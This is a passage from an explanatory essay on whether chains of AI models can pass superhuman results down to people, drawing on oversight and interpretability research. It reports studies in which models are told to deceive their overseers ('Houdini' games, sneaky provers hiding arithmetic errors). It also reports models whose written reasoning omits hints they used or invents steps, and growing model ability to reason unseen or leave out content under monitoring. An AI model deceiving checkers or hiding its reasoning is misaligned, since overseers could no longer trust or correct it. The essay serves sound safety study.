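Engels and colleagues used the lines fitted to each game to estimate the chance of success across a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for wargames. They were lower for wider gaps.

Debate's score of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. A random player would almost never win the other games, so debate's lead over them mostly reflects how much easier it is to win by luck.

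All four rates are also extrapolations. The models' general scores ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points stronger. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue straight beyond that range. The researchers also tested only single steps and multiplied the results, so no model that had passed one game went on to oversee the next. They instructed the Houdinis to deceive the Guards, and instructed deception may be easier or harder to catch than deception a model has learned in training.

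The same multiplication applies when explanations pass down the chain. If M3 has to judge whether M4's explanation is honest, M3 is the Guard and M4 is the Houdini, and the same holds at each link below. But the four rates assume a Houdini that is trying to win, so they are weak evidence about how M3 would handle an honest M4 whose explanation is merely too hard. An honest M4 could also help M3 find mistakes in the explanation.

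A descent also has to succeed more times than a ladder, because each new answer needs its own explanation, while a model that people have good reason to trust can be used for many answers. If a chain has a 95% chance of passing on each answer correctly, it is more likely than not to get at least one of 14 answers wrong. Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for oversight that developers have to repeat at regular intervals, where a single failure could mean permanent loss of control.

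### When models make the same mistakes

Like the earlier estimates for explanation chains, these rates assume that steps fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors worse or better.

There is good evidence that language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

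Goel and colleagues measured this with a score that allows for the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they instead agree on 80%, that is 14.7 points above the expected agreement, out of a possible 34.7, so their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

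Goel and colleagues also tested nine models as judges, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

Students trained on weak labels gained more when their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. Part of the gain came from knowledge the supervisor had and the student lacked. On questions the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42% of the time. Bringing out what the student already knew can't explain those answers, so OpenAI's original account of why the method works was incomplete.

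### Why shared mistakes hurt checks most

A chain can be more likely to succeed when its links make the same mistakes. The earlier figure of 66% for four links that each work nine times in ten assumed independent failures. If all four fail on the same answers, the figure is 90%, because the failures overlap. So the products that Engels and colleagues calculated could be too pessimistic. They could also be too optimistic, if a model that passes one step with a slight flaw is then a worse overseer than the models in the experiments were.

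The greater harm is to the checks. Suppose four models check an explanation and each misses 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, one flaw in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they all miss the same flaws, one in ten does. People who saw that an explanation had passed all four checks couldn't tell from that alone which case they were in.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers. If they wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is:

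p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. If the weaker checker also makes every mistake the better one makes, the figure is 5% and the weaker checker adds nothing.

The results on panels of debate judges suggested choosing checkers from different model families, but this did little to stop two models accepting the same false claims in a test by Gorbett and colleagues, who read judgements from the internal states of 15 models. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The checkers' accuracy mattered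 more than whether they came from the same family.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote didn't always select it. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

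### Shared mistakes on the way down

These findings apply to explanation chains more directly than PGR or the Elo results do, because each receiver has to judge the explanation it reads. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers against their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted mistakes they would have made too. They underrated more accurate models because they marked a correct answer as wrong whenever their own was wrong.

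Both problems could occur at a single link. M3 may reject M4's answer on exactly the questions that M4 gets right and M3 would get wrong. When M4 checks M3's restatement for errors, it may approve a mistake that it would have made itself. But Kim and colleagues gave their judges no explanations, and a good explanation might persuade M3 to accept M4's answer. Nobody has measured how often explanations have this effect along a series of models.

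Explanations can also spread mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model is more likely to adopt another's wrong answer if it already finds that answer plausible. Of two explainers with the same error rate, the one whose mistakes resemble the reader's own can therefore do more harm. Such a mistake could pass easily from M4 to M3 and on to M2, because each reader would already find it plausible.

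This creates a trade-off in choosing models for a chain. Closely related models may be better at reading each other's internal states, as the experiments on self-explanation suggested, but they are also more likely to share mistakes. Developers could use related models to explain and unrelated ones to check, although Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest the benefit would be modest. They would do better to test the models on problems with known answers and measure how often the checker misses the same flaws as the explainer than to rely on the two having different makers.

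When nobody knows the answers, Gorbett and colleagues suggest testing models on pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake, which people can spot without knowing the right answer. In an explanation chain, developers could put opposite versions of a key step to M4 and M3 separately. After correcting for the models' bias towards answering "yes", this kind of test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in their written answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the test can't distinguish from agreement on the right answer.

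## Training models to write solutions that weaker models can check

A checker that shares the explainer's blind spots will miss the same flaws. Training the checker on wrong solutions written to fool it might help. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people could check them too. In an explanation chain, this would be like training M4 to write for M1 and then showing the text to P.

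"Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs" first shows why such training might be necessary. Rewarding a model only for getting school mathematics problems right raised its accuracy, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

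### Two provers and a small verifier

Anil and colleagues had introduced prover-verifier games in 2021. A prover supports an answer with some text, and a less capable verifier decides whether to accept it. They proved that the rules of the game affect whether it settles on a useful outcome, and tried it on toy problems. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the verifier moves first and the prover adapts to it. The goal is a verifier and a helpful prover with two properties:

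- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

If provers can be any function, the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Real neural networks can only approximate this.

One large model plays both the helpful prover and a "sneaky" one, depending on its instructions. Training goes in rounds:

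1. The developers train a fresh verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. They train the prover on a separate set of problems. In its helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's examples and start the next round.

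The size of the reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 3 points above average earns 3, and a wrong one with that score loses 3. The sneaky role reverses these rewards. Any solution that scores below average loses 1, whether it is right or wrong.

The researchers also tried a reward that always put the assigned role ahead of persuasiveness, but this worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions remained easy to tell apart by style, so the verifier could probably score well by recognising which prover had written a solution, without checking the mathematics.

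The problems came from a public collection of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT wrote. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. In an early solution to a problem about selling lemonade, it digressed into the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a solution from round 3, it calculated how much paint two flatmates needed for 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. The rest of the arithmetic was consistent with this mistake, so the solution had each flatmate paying $100 instead of $75.

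The verifiers improved too. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them in three ways. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

### Whether people could check the solutions too

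In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions under the same 45-second limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and it solved substantially more problems. But it still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a legibility tax.

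Training a model to write solutions that a small verifier could check also helped people check them, which surprised the researchers. This is probably the most direct evidence that a weak model can stand in for a person when developers train an explainer. But the original model had learned from human-written mathematics, and the training kept its solutions as legible as they had been while accuracy rose, but didn't make them clearer.

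In a pilot study, rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no assigned roles, did not significantly improve people's judgements. The study also found that sneaky solutions from later rounds fooled people more often. But only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected both results.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable. Asked for the age of a girl's father, for example, the prover concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect this happened because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier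 very similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

This is awkward for an explanation chain, which relies on small capability gaps. If M4 learns to write only for M3, its near equal, M4's solutions may be no easier for the weaker models and people further down the chain to follow. M3 and M2 would then have to simplify them, and each would need training with a reader weaker than itself.

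The experiment also measured only whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones. It didn't test whether they could explain a solution or apply it to a new problem, so it provides evidence about assurance but very little about understanding. Like the filter for weak labels, the method needs training problems with known answers, so the model would have to keep writing legible solutions on problems too hard for people to solve.

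### Separating the working from the explanation

Grade-school problems are now a dated test, since current models can solve far harder ones. But one of the paper's suggestions has become more relevant. Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the legibility tax, because they used one text as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested that one model could instead solve the problem in whatever way works best, and a second could turn its working into something people can check.

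Today's reasoning models already separate their working from their answers to some extent, writing out long working before they answer. Outsiders often can't read this working. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of AI companies' controls, OpenAI gives users only summaries of it, and some Anthropic models omit it by default. The separation is also incomplete inside the model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same model writes both the working and the answer, so rewarding it for better answers can also change how it writes its working.

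The adversarial part of the method has a close relative in debate training, such as Kenton and colleagues' experiments with a critic.

### Handing one model's reasoning to another

A solution that one small model can check might depend on that model's quirks. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (January 2026), Pal, Bau and Singh tested whether one model's explanations work for other models. They took one model's reasoning on a problem, had another model delete any statement of the final answer, and inserted the rest into a third model as if it were that model's own reasoning. Then they recorded the third model's answer.

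The main test used 100 questions that asked for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. The table shows the percentage that each of five models answered correctly with different working.

| Model that answers | No working | Its own | From GPT-OSS-20B | From Nemotron 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 10 | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18 | 24 | 44 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45 | 43 | 43 | 24 |
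| QwQ-32B | 36 | 38 | 40 | 30 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38 | 41 | 44 | 34 |

This is close to the single-link test proposed earlier, which measures how much of the gap between explainer and reader an explanation closes. With GPT-OSS-20B's working, OpenThinker-7B closed the whole gap, and the much smaller Nemotron closed 12 points of a 29-point gap, or about 41%. Differences of a few points mean little with only 100 questions, but these differences are large.

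These results still don't show that the weaker models understood anything. If a calculation is missing only its last line, the reader has very little left to do. Testing understanding would have required new questions that applied the same method to a different patient.

Bad explanations also lowered the accuracy of the model that received them. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% right without any working, but only 24% when given Nemotron's working. In an explanation chain, a garbled restatement from M2 could make M1 do worse than it would with no explanation.

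Sharing working also made models agree more. On the medical questions, agreement rose from 25% to 66%. But the models' average accuracy never exceeded 40% with any shared working, so at least 26 of the 66 points must have been agreement on wrong answers. On a second set of tasks, where models described the rule behind five examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers then rated four kinds of explanation for clarity. They tended to prefer the kinds that made models agree, more strongly than they preferred the kinds that led to right answers. They found GPT-OSS-20B's working significantly less clear than DAPO's, although the two were about equally useful to other models. The study was small, and the participants rated the explanations without having to use them. But it suggests that an explanation could easily be wrong even if several models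 accept it and P finds it clear.

Reinforcement learning can make models agree more often without making them more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on the medical questions. After training, reasoning from the small DeepSeek model led other models to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. Training the other model, a small Llama, improved both measures, and accuracy rose from 25% to 44%.

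A model's working seems to carry information that summaries lose. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the company protects its models' exact working from outsiders who might train competing models on it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes the company's finding that student models learned more from the exact working than from high-level summaries. Those students trained on the text, while a reader in a chain would only read it. Still, a chain that starts from a summary of M4's working may have lost something that M3 could use.

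### A solution that checks out and a record of how it was found

A solution that people can check is different from a record of how a model found it. The record, a model's written working, is often called its chain of thought. It looks like the natural first link because M4 seems to have explained everything there already. Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people can check, and their test of legibility ignores how the prover reached its answer.

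Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of two numbers of that size. When asked how it did the sum, it describes adding the digits and carrying the one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where the text leaves out part of the real computation. The steps it describes are still a good solution that a child could check.

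The opposite can happen too. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value, 13, when it adds up the sides. Its answer is right, but a reader who followed the steps would get a different one. The model must have got 13 in a way it didn't write down.

Barez and colleagues say that in a faithful account, each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, every important cause must be included, and the reasoning must be sound. They treat soundness as less strict, since a faithful account of bad reasoning will be unsound. In one test they cite, researchers slipped an answer into the question. When the models used that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned doing so only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, a model worked backwards from 4 to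 invent a calculation that produced it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that working which leaves out a hint may only be incomplete, because no short text can describe everything a network computes. They tested three small models whose working almost never mentioned such hints. Replacing the working with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of these cases, so the text had often affected the answer. When a hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. The other two models did so less than half the time, and extra attempts barely increased mentions when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

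That is a fair defence of written reasoning against the claim that it is made up afterwards. It helps an explanation chain less, because M3 needs the reasons M4 left out, even if the rest is accurate. Comparing several accounts from M4 might recover some of the missing reasons.

Such omissions matter less for a proof than for a prediction like the earlier one about the drug. A proof justifies its conclusion no matter how M4 found it, while the prediction may have no separate argument to check.

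### How much reasoning can stay unwritten

The structure of a Transformer gives one good reason to expect difficult reasoning to appear in the text. Information passes up through a fixed number of layers, and the model can send results back to the first layer only by writing a word and reading it again. A long series of steps that each depend on the one before therefore has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) made this argument, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) made it precise.

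Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read. It counts only steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Adding eight numbers takes three such steps, because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last two results. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the depth is at most:

11,322 + 20 × log₂(length of the text)

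At the longest text the model can handle, this comes to 11,662 steps, and doubling the length adds only 20. Each step is a single arithmetic operation, so the total amounts to far fewer steps of reasoning, and the true depth may be lower. A model that writes a thousand words can do roughly a thousand computations of this depth in a row.

Other designs remove the limit. A recurrent network passes its internal state from one word to the next, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some proposed models feed their internal state back in place of written words. If people can't read those states, a whole train of thought could stay hidden.

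Recent evidence suggests that models can already do much more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

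In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigated the causes and found that models that predict text better after their general training can also reason better without writing. Some design changes have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, points to reports that Astra is a looped Transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers several times before writing a word. Four loops would roughly quadruple its opaque serial depth. If OpenAI is right about general training, the problem will grow even without such designs, because training models to predict text better is one of the main ways developers improve them.

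Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to deliberately change how they wrote out their reasoning. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. These findings don't show how often models reshape their reasoning or leave out content without being told to.

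Even when a model has to write to solve a problem, the text may not answer the reader's question. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave its answer. M4 might need to write out a long calculation but choose the method without writing anything. M3 could then check every line and still not learn why anyone would try that method, which is often what a mathematician reading a proof most wants to know.

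M4's raw working is therefore better used as material for an explanation than as the first link in the chain. It may contain failed attempts that show why a simpler approach doesn't work, and M3 could ask about steps that the finished solution leaves out. For a proof, M4 could then write a separate explanation, which wouldn't have to record how M4 found the proof. M4 could be trained to do this with weaker models checking its explanations, much as Kirchner and colleagues trained their model. A prediction that rests on a learned pattern is harder to explain this way, because the pattern may never appear in the working.

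## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its skill depends on patterns that it doesn't express in words. People have mostly learned from it by studying its games and guessing the reasons for its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for these patterns inside the network and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They released an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

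There was some reason to expect that people could understand these patterns. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. The match may be only partial, though. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50% to 65% from its deeper ones, which looks like a mild case of ontology mismatch.

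### Finding concepts without naming them

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction, which assigns a weight to each activation. They multiply the activations by their weights and add the results to get a score for the position. A high score means that the concept is strongly present.

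Nobody had labelled any positions with the concepts they were looking for, so they used AlphaZero's own comparisons between plans:

1. Take a position and record the line of play that AlphaZero's search rates best, along with several lines that it rates clearly worse.
2. Run the positions in all these lines through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Look for directions that score the best line at least as high as the worse ones at every step.
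4. Of those directions, keep the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring plus and minus signs. Most of its weights will be zero.

In symbols, with v for the direction and z⁺ and z⁻ for the activations in the better and worse lines, the task is to make the total weight of v as small as possible while

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

If a layer had only two activations, they might be (4, 1) and then (5, 3) in the best line, and (3, 2) and then (2, 6) in a worse line. A direction that puts all its weight on the first number scores the best line 4 and 5 and the worse line 3 and 2, so it qualifies. Putting all the weight on the second number would fail, because the best line would score 1 and 3 and the worse line 2 and 6. One of the layers the researchers actually used had 16,384 activations. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as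 the loss of a piece.

A direction that separates good lines from bad ones may not be the reason AlphaZero preferred the good ones, since other patterns could separate them equally well. The researchers also looked only for concepts that a single direction can represent, and they acknowledge that there may be others.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. To find ideas that were also new to people, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and measured how many independent directions each set's activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately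 from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games.

This test of novelty compares games, which don't fully reflect what players know. Grandmasters may understand an idea well but rarely use it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### A weaker AlphaZero as the pupil

Many of the directions were useless for teaching because they applied to only one position or captured nothing that would improve anyone's play. To remove these, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through its training:

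1. They collected positions that exemplified the concept and split them at random into a set for teaching and a set for testing.
2. As the pupil, they chose the latest saved version that picked the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It could play chess but apparently didn't know the concept.
3. They trained the pupil to match the finished AlphaZero's move probabilities on the teaching positions.
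4. They counted how often the two chose the same move on the test positions, which the pupil had not seen in training.

They also trained pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because almost any lesson from a much stronger player might help. Those pupils improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of examples of a concept, a pupil did as well on that concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. The pupils taught with these examples also did better on random positions, so they had probably also learned some general chess.

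This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

The pupil did part of M3's job in an explanation chain, since its progress showed whether a weaker player could learn something from M4's examples and apply it to new cases. Using a weak model to stand in for a person learning an idea is closer to a test of understanding than the prover-verifier games described earlier, where a small model stood in for a person judging a solution.

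But the pupil only helped the researchers choose the lessons. It didn't teach the grandmasters, who studied AlphaZero's examples directly. The pupil also learned by having its parameters adjusted, which people can't do, and it had the same design and early training as AlphaZero. According to the 2023 version, a concept that an AI can learn may still be impossible to teach to people. The filter is therefore more useful for rejecting bad lessons than for identifying good ones, because if the pupil can't learn a concept from examples, a person probably can't either.

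### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

All four grandmasters held current or former world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of rated players. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total, and went through three phases:

1. They tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with the lines that AlphaZero rated best.
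3. They tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

According to the 2023 version, the grandmasters worked at home, with two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour to study the solutions. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
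| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues conclude that most of the concepts were learnable, but they call the trial only a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

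The trial may be even less conclusive than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. That looks too small, because with eight gains, two losses and three ties averaging 0.85, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, so chance alone is not a very likely explanation.

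A bigger problem is that the researchers report no comparison group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, the players may simply have started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such strong players already look for non-obvious ideas. The new puzzles may also have been easier. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions, as in the control for the experiment with the weaker AlphaZero, although it would be hard to recruit enough players this strong.

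### Using an idea that nobody can state

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. Several moves later, White could come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose without that pawn move.

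In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares White to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is roughly about using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by placing one's own pieces better, though this could describe a lot of good chess. They admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

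The players seem to have gained part of what understanding requires. They could apply something to new positions, but nobody tested whether they could explain it. They described their thinking only in free-form comments, such as one that called a plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". A grandmaster who can use a concept but not state it may have to teach it to the next person with examples too.

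Teaching by example avoided the risk of an unfaithful explanation, since the examples came with no reasons that could be false. But the players had to work out the reasons themselves, and could have got them wrong while still finding the right moves.

Teaching and marking are also unusually easy in chess. AlphaZero's strength gives players good reason to trust its moves, and they can play out a line to see what happens. Someone learning a new concept for predicting a drug's effects would have much less evidence to judge it by. The blog post *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors* says it was difficult to find tasks on which AI outperformed people and could therefore teach them, and names chess as an obvious candidate. Mathematics now provides many more such tasks.

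### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides much more evidence, though from a less controlled setting. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and later programs were stronger. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), no person has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With that gap, the best human player would win, on average, about one game in 1,600.

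People learned from these programs without a series of intermediate models. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Their decision quality barely changed for 66 years, then began to rise after 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and these became associated with better decisions. The study does not establish whether the new moves caused the improvement.

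The timing suggests that watching a superhuman player isn't enough. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from 2014 to 2020. For each move, they used the program Leela Zero to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. On average, the program's choice gave a chance 3.52 percentage points higher.

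After AlphaGo's victory, professionals could study its moves but had to guess at the reasons for them, and the gap between their play and the AI's barely narrowed. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero became freely available in October 2017. Leela Zero showed the moves it had considered, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. Shin and colleagues also compared players who had access to such programs with men doing compulsory military service, who didn't, and found that only those with access improved significantly.

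Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning and not just from its actions. The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts this explanation. It's also plausible that players improved because they had far more examples and immediate feedback on their mistakes. AlphaGo left a limited number of games to study, but anyone with Leela Zero could get its move in any position. The comparison with soldiers shows that access mattered, but not which feature of the program helped. The "reasoning" consisted of moves and probabilities, with no explanation in words, so it was much like what the grandmasters saw in the chess trial.

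The improvement also came mostly in each player's first 50 moves, and the gap hardly changed later in the game. Similar positions recur often in openings, so players can memorise good replies, whereas later positions vary much more. If players had gained a general understanding of the programs' ideas, it should have helped them more in unfamiliar positions. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites research on Go by Choi and colleagues, who found that decision quality eventually rose by about two percentage points and that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

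Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found changes beyond the opening. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. A high value means one move can affect several fights at once. Professionals since 2016 have sustained higher values than their predecessors, closer to the programs' values. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were improving yet still weaker than professionals, so superhuman AI can't be the whole explanation. Human error rates also rise as fights accumulate, which suggests that players have adopted the programs' complicated style faster than they have learned to handle it.

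Schut and colleagues suggest making future chess lessons interactive, so that players could try their own move, see AlphaZero's reply and find out why their plan fails. Go players could already do this with Leela Zero, which may be another reason it taught them more than AlphaGo's games did. A model that can talk could also give the reasons in words. A player can test some of those reasons on the board, but outside games, learners would need another way to check that an explanation was faithful.

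## The Navier–Stokes proof and its two versions that do not match

Mathematicians can check answers more strictly than chess players can, because Lean can verify every step of a proof. But Lean verifies only the formal version, and people mostly read a different one. A prominent example from September 2026 involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force, while its energy stays bounded. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

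According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to produce a Lean version. The written paper is about 165 pages long, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the Lean code at about 230,000 lines. As *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out, producing formal proofs was extremely tedious until very recently.

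### The version people can read

Any flow of an incompressible fluid satisfies the equations for some outside force, because one can define the force as whatever the other terms leave over. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth.

The written proof uses a whirlpool that shrinks to a point. When time τ remains before the blowup, the whirlpool's radius is roughly τ^(1/2), its height τ^(1/2 − h) and its speed τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. As τ approaches zero, the speed grows without limit. But the whirlpool's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, which is about τ^(1/2 − 3h), so the energy approaches zero.

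The whirlpool has to join the calmer fluid around it, and in the ring where they meet, the leftover force would become infinite. The proof adds rapid ripples there, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part. The ripples introduce smaller errors, which repeated corrections reduce until the remaining force is smooth.

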